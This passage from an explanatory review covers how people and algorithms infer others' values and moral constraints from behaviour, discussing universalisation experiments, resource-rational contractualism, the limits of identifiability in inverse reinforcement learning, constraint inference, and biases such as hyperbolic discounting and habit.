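These answers show that people care about more than total gain, but people could give them without imagining a negotiation. A rule that people must pay for damage they cause would also favour Steve over Carol. A rule against doing something to someone's property when he would object would explain why the neighbour's attitude matters. To distinguish these rules from bargaining, researchers could change how much each side stands to lose without an agreement, while keeping the damage and the neighbour's consent the same.

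### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Imagining a negotiation is harder when more people are involved. Levine and colleagues suggest that people may then use a shortcut called universalisation, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but everyone is already free to become one and few want to.

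Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, tested the idea with a story about 20 people fishing on holiday. A new hook catches more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nobody suffers, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the other people aren't interested in it, while in the second they would all like to use it but hold back because they worry about the fish.

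Across this story and four similar ones, 76 per cent of the judgements made by 608 participants allowed John to act when nobody else was interested, compared with 44 per cent when everyone was. John would do no harm in either version, and no rule forbade the hook, so a penalty for actual harm or for breaking an existing rule would not explain the difference.

Participants might still have taken the others' restraint as a sign of an unwritten rule. In a second experiment, everyone was interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and the researchers varied only whether the hook could wipe out the fish. Fifty-one per cent of participants allowed John to use the hook when it could, compared with 93 per cent when it couldn't.

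The model compares two imaginary situations, one in which nobody acts and one in which all n interested people do:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ [U(0) − U(n)] + b))

Here U is the total utility for everyone involved, τ sets how strongly the difference affects the judgement, and b is a general leaning towards or against acceptance. Suppose the lake is worth 10 to the group if nobody uses the hook, 11 if two people do and 7 if all 20 do. With τ = 1 and b = 0, the probability of judging John's act acceptable is 0.73 if two people are interested and 0.05 if all 20 are.

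Most people did not follow this pattern in a later experiment, in which each participant judged six cases with different numbers of interested people. Fifty-five per cent judged John's act acceptable in every case, and 18 per cent in none. Only the other 27 per cent changed their answers, mainly around the number at which the fish would suffer. The researchers excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing questions about the story, so these shares may not hold more widely.

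Levine and colleagues also told children aged four to eleven about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In the first story they heard, children were more likely to allow this when nobody else wanted a rock. Of the 180 who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer as the theory predicts, and 11 changed it the other way. This is modest evidence that some children universalise well before they could learn the idea from philosophy.

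### When a rule is good enough

According to *Resource-rational contractualism*, people approximate the agreements they would ideally reach, because imagining a negotiation before every act would leave little time for anything else. They may follow a rule when it works well enough, and think about consequences or what others would accept when it doesn't. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, describe the ideal as a negotiation among everyone affected, under ideal conditions.

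On this theory, a constraint can usually rule an option out and still be open to reconsideration. The tip-jar customer may leave small sums alone without thinking, because working out whether the theft would be justified isn't worth the effort. When a lot is at stake, he may think it through and still decide not to steal, because the staff would never agree to it.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *Resource-rational moral judgment* that people relied more on effortful reasoning and less on a general rule when the stakes in two moral dilemmas were higher. The penalty model also predicts that people will break rules more often when they have more to gain. A better test would raise only the rule-breaker's gain and prevent him from sharing it. The penalty model predicts that people would then be more accepting of the rule-breaking, but someone who asks what the victim would agree to would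 have no new reason to accept it.

*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that limited computing capacity alone doesn't determine which kind of moral reasoning people use. Resource-rational contractualism needs to specify in advance when a problem is unusual or important enough to make someone reconsider a rule. Otherwise it can explain both obedience and exceptions after the fact.

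### Writing constraints as rewards

A modeller can imitate a limit by giving every forbidden act a lower reward than any permitted one, but this fails when an act carries only a small risk of wrongdoing, as with the stranger's cup. She could instead remove the forbidden acts and assume the person maximises reward over the rest. She would then need a list of forbidden acts as well as a reward function, and neither would explain why people get angry when someone offers them money to give up a sacred value.

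Guzmán and colleagues already describe people's answers with a utility function, so their results need no such rewriting. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers matter equally, the average weight on civilians was 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, 0.61 when neither group had chosen it and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The researchers suggest that the mind builds a new function for each situation and then discards it. If so, people can weigh values consistently without one lasting reward function, and a modeller still has to explain where the weights come from.

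Universalisation and virtual bargaining can also be expressed as penalties, if the description of the situation includes enough about other people. John's reward function could contain a penalty for using the hook whenever more than seven people would like to use it. But he would need another penalty for picking mushrooms and another for digging clams, whereas the question "what if everyone felt free to do this?" covers all three. An observer can also use the question to work out when the constraint should lapse. If most of the others lost interest in the hook, an observer who knew John's reason for avoiding it would expect him to start using it, while one who had learned only that he avoids it would expect him to keep avoiding it.

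## How much of a person's values behaviour can reveal

An observer normally sees only a few of a person's choices, but seeing more of them would not be enough on its own to reveal her values. Even if he knew what the woman in the café example would do in every possible situation, he couldn't work out what she values without also assuming something about how her values lead to her actions.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

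The simplest difficulty is that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour (Scobee and Sastry, 2019, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). If nothing earns a reward, every policy earns the same total, so the woman's policy is as good as any other. Doubling all her rewards also leaves her best choices unchanged.

Other changes are harder to spot. Suppose we add 4 to her reward whenever she arrives at the bank and subtract 4 whenever she leaves it. Every route past the bank gains 4 and then loses it again, so no route becomes better or worse. From her walks alone, the observer can't tell whether she enjoys reaching the bank and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about the bank at all. Computer scientists call this change potential shaping. In general, it replaces the reward r(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ with

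r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ can give any number to each state, and γ is again the discount factor. The factor γ reduces the bonus for arriving because the penalty for leaving comes one step later and so counts for less.

Chance creates a further ambiguity. Suppose the farther café has fresh buns on half of mornings, and the woman finds out only when she gets there. A reward of 6 with buns and 2 without has the same average as a reward of 4 every time, so she would make the same walks in either case.

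In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when the only differences between them come from multiplying by a positive number, potential shaping, and moving reward between chance outcomes without changing the average. The ambiguity does no harm while the woman's surroundings stay the same. But if the café starts baking buns every morning, one reward function gives 6 for going there and the other still gives 4. Watching her in several environments can therefore rule out some candidates. Rawat and Rust report that economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices face the same problem.

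An observer can learn more from someone who makes mistakes than from someone who never does. If a woman always picks the better of two cafés, an observer can't tell whether its reward is higher by 1 or by 100. If she follows the softmax rule with β = 1 and goes to the worse café one morning in four, its reward must be lower by ln 3, or about 1.1. Skalse and Abate's results imply that an observer who knows her complete softmax policy can work out how she ranks all policies, including those she would rarely follow. But the observer has to know that her mistakes follow the softmax rule.

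### Perfectly rational or perfectly irrational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who doesn't know how rational a person is. They model the person as a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

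Here are three explanations of the woman's coffee habits, with the reward each one gives to her options.

| What she wants | How she chooses | Farther café | Corner café | No coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good coffee | Always picks the highest reward | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| To avoid coffee, especially good coffee | Always picks the lowest reward | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Nothing | Goes to the farther café if it is open, otherwise to the corner one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

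All three explanations predict that she will go to the farther café, or to the corner café if the farther one closes. New situations don't distinguish the first two, because the second reverses both her wishes and how she pursues them, and the two reversals always cancel out. Yet the explanations differ completely on what would be good for her, and a friend who believed the second would try to keep her away from coffee.

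Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out the second and third explanations, which most people would dismiss as absurd. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, so the explanation that makes the woman perfectly irrational is almost exactly as simple as the one that makes her rational.

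The third explanation may be simpler than the truth. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy itself. An explanation that consists of the policy and a reward of zero contains almost nothing else. A sensible account of a real person would have to include much more, such as how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

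The claim that a sensible account must be longer is a conjecture supported by arguments. The result about reversed explanations doesn't depend on that conjecture, and requires only a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour or which rewards are likely. One such assumption is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. The inverse planning models build this in through the softmax rule, so their success can't show that anyone could discover the assumption from behaviour alone.

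### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate prove that a roughly correct model of how people choose does not guarantee an observer a roughly correct idea of what they want.

One of their results concerns the discount factor. Suppose the woman's discount factor is 0.91, but the observer thinks it is 0.90. One of the reward functions that seem to him to fit equally well adds 900 when she arrives at the bank and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves one step later. By his calculation, the two cancel out (900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0). With her real discount factor, they leave a penalty of 10 (900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10). If he uses this reward function to plan a walk for her, he will take almost any detour to avoid the bank, although she doesn't mind it.

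Any error in the discount factor, however small, leads to a large mistake for some reward functions. The same is true of errors about how actions affect the world, such as how often the café has buns. Errors about β do much less harm. An observer who thinks the woman is more erratic than she is will overestimate how much she cares about everything, but will still rank her options correctly.

Skalse and Abate also show that very different reward functions can produce almost the same behaviour. With β = 1, if the woman prefers the farther café by 0.01, she goes there on 50.25 per cent of mornings. If she prefers the corner café by 0.01, she still goes to the farther one on 49.75 per cent. An observer would need many thousands of mornings to tell these preferences apart. Their measure of error ignores how strongly a person cares, so it treats mistaking one preference for the other as a complete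 reversal, even though this woman would hardly notice the difference.

These results describe the worst case. An observer who assumes that ordinary people don't gain and lose 1,000 units of reward at the bank will never consider the reward function that misled him above. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, provided the true one is still among them. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of how people choose could lead to large errors about their rewards, but the errors shrank as the model improved.

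### What an avoided shortcut reveals

If an observer already knows what someone wants, he can use her behaviour to infer which limits she respects. Suppose a woman wants to get home with as little effort as possible. Crossing a private lawn takes 3 units of effort, walking along the road takes 4, and walking by the canal takes 5. She always takes the road, even though the lawn would be easier, so something probably keeps her off the lawn.

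Scobee and Sastry turned this reasoning into an algorithm. It starts from the softmax rule, applied to whole routes, and asks which prohibition would make the observed routes most probable. Ruling out a route makes all the others more likely, and the effect is greatest when the excluded route was the most attractive. In the example, with β = 1, the woman should take the lawn 67 per cent of the time if she is free to, the road 24 per cent and the canal 9 per cent. After five walks along the road, the evidence favours each of these prohibitions over no prohibition by the following ratios:

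- about 240 to 1 if only the lawn is off limits;
- about 1.6 to 1 if only the canal is;
- about 1,100 to 1 if both are.

The last figure shows a weakness in the method. Forbidding everything the woman hasn't done always fits her behaviour best, however little she has done. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one prohibition at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stop when another would improve it only slightly.

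They tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and first worked out a reward function from walks across the empty space. From the later walks, the algorithm correctly inferred that something blocked the middle, but it missed some blocked squares and wrongly marked three others. Behaviour also can't reveal a rule against something that nobody is tempted to do. In a simulated test, the algorithm failed to find a ban on moving diagonally backwards, because hardly anyone would have wanted to move that way.

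The method relies on assumptions that an observer of ethical behaviour can seldom make. The observer must already know the person's rewards, and rarely gets to watch the same people before and after a moral rule applies, as Scobee and Sastry did with the obstacle. The algorithm also requires that nobody breaks the rule, so if the woman crosses the lawn once, it can no longer identify the lawn as off limits. It doesn't distinguish between what someone can't do and what they mustn't do. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and accelerate gently because its engine is weak, and both count as constraints.

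Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes methods for soft constraints, which limit only the average amount of wrongdoing. A soft constraint can look exactly like a penalty until circumstances change. If the woman allows herself to cross the lawn on one walk in 20, a penalty of 3.6 predicts exactly that rate. Suppose roadworks then add 2 to the cost of both other routes. An observer who has learned the penalty will expect her to cross on 28 per cent of her walks, while one who has learned the limit will still expect 5 per cent.

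Most methods still assume that the rewards are known, because different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. The woman may avoid the lawn because it is private or because she dislikes wet grass. Even with known rewards, several sets of constraints may fit. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains that researchers therefore look for the smallest set that explains the behaviour well, and that finding it exactly takes too much computation.

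### Allowing for mistakes, habits and inattention

An observer who treats every mistake as random noise will misjudge the values of someone who makes the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man plans to swim before work, but the way to the pool leads past a bakery. He values a swim at 8 and a bun at 5, but he discounts each by dividing it by 1 plus the number of minutes until he gets it. At home, the bun is four minutes away and worth 5/5 = 1, while the swim is six minutes away and worth 8/7 ≈ 1.14, so he sets out for the pool. At the bakery door, the bun is worth 5 and the swim, still two minutes away, is worth only 8/3 ≈ 2.7, so he buys the bun.

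Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting. An observer who allows only for random mistakes will become more certain every day that the man prefers buns to swimming, while one who allows for hyperbolic discounting can also explain why he packs his swimming things each morning. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a model that makes this kind of allowance. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, it uses Bayesian inference to infer a person's preferences and planning biases together. That is possible because the model considers only particular biases, which don't include that of a man who hates swimming and always does the opposite of what he wants.

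People also act from habit. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues argue in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016) that people's theory of mind would be "startlingly incomplete" if they always interpreted others as rational planners. Their experiments, mentioned earlier, suggest that people do allow for habit.

An observer who allows for habit avoids some mistakes, but he also learns less from each action he sees. In the earlier calculation, one walk to the farther café raised the probability that the woman preferred its coffee from 0.50 to 0.88. If the observer thinks that on half of all mornings she goes there out of habit, whichever coffee she currently prefers, the same walk raises the probability only to 0.63.

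Limited attention creates similar problems. A driver who steers onto ice may be reckless, or may not have noticed it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) assumes that drivers plan with a simplified picture of the road, which includes an object only if considering it is worth the mental effort. Each driver can have biases, such as a tendency to overlook ice. To test whether an observer could detect these biases, the researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and recorded 125 journeys by each.

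Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered biases about cones better than biases about parked cars. The penalty was 10 for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, so even a driver who tends to overlook parked cars usually has good reason to notice them. Biases about the things that matter most may therefore be the hardest to detect. The study avoids the problem of inferring rewards and biases together, because the researchers already knew the drivers' rewards. All the drivers were simulated, even in a further test based on recordings of real traffic.

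Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied people playing two computer games. In one, 52 people crossed a road, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a motorway. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method assumes that players consider the whole future. The researchers' version assumes that they look only a limited distance ahead, and that this distance can vary with the situation. On rounds not used in training, the researchers' version correctly predicted 65 per cent of actions in the road-crossing game and 72 per cent in the driving game, compared with 55 and 63 per cent for the standard method.

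The two methods nevertheless inferred similar rewards. The improvement seems to have come from a better account of how people plan rather than of what they want. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model's inferred rewards are correct.

### People who are still finding out what they like

The woman may not know which coffee she prefers until she has tried both. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone who is learning by trial and error. They first assume only that the learner's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then simply guess that her best option is whatever she chose last. His total loss from wrong guesses is at most slightly greater than her total loss from bad choices.

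But he can't count on learning how much she likes the other options. Suppose she tries a few films and settles on thrillers. She might like comedies almost as much or far less, and after a while she would watch thrillers either way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a good estimate of the full reward function from watching a learner like this.

The observer can learn more if the learner's choices come to follow the softmax rule. If she ends up watching thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and romances 10 per cent, then with β = 1 she values thrillers about 0.7 more than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than romances. The researchers prove that the error in such estimates shrinks, on average, as she keeps choosing. Again, the observer can work out how much she likes each option only because he knows what form her remaining mistakes take.

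### Whether human success shows that the problem is soluble

People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this agreement depends on shared assumptions rather than behaviour alone. Their result applies to people as well as machines, so these assumptions must go beyond simplicity, and people can't have learned them from watching behaviour.

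These assumptions may come partly from the observer's own experience. He knows that he usually tries to get what he wants. If he assumes that the woman is like him, he will never seriously consider that she hates coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants. A shared upbringing can supply further assumptions, such as that most people dislike pain and that parents care about their children.

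People can also learn about each other's values through conversation. If the woman avoids the corner café because of a promise to her sister, a colleague might watch her for years without guessing the reason, but he could ask her. The mathematical problem remains, though, because speaking is also behaviour. A perfectly irrational woman who hated coffee might say that she loved it. Her words help her colleague only if he assumes that people usually mean what they say, which is reasonable in most offices but not always in a negotiation.

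Agreement among observers also doesn't show that they are right. In *Mindreading is an Asynchronous Joint Activity*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill argue that we shouldn't judge people's skill at reading minds by how accurately they identify mental states. They point out that even in a false-belief task, the evidence fits many beliefs. A boy whose chocolate was moved while he was out might still guess where it is if he knows that his mother prefers to keep food in a different cupboard. And when someone's choices conflict, an observer has to decide which of them express what the person really wants and which are mistakes. Apperly and colleagues conclude that a skilled mind reader reaches conclusions that other people would accept as plausible and appropriate.

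They are right that observers must fill many gaps with assumptions, but their conclusion seems too strong. If everyone in the office agrees that the woman loves the farther café's coffee, but she drinks it only because of her promise, they are all wrong, and she could probably correct them.

People don't always agree on how to explain behaviour or whether it is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite experiments by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

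People make some systematic errors when they infer values from behaviour. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The students tended to think the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side. Some inference of this kind may be reasonable, since people might argue more convincingly for a view they hold. But an observer who gives too little weight to the situation will also mistake obedience for enthusiasm, and will think people held back when they had no opportunity to act.

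To measure accuracy directly, researchers need to know what the actor values. In most of the maze and story experiments, they instead compared people's judgements with a model's predictions. Collette and colleagues did measure accuracy, and their participants correctly identified the actors' tastes in food. But those actors were programs without duties, habits or promises, so participants could treat each choice as a sign of what the actor liked.
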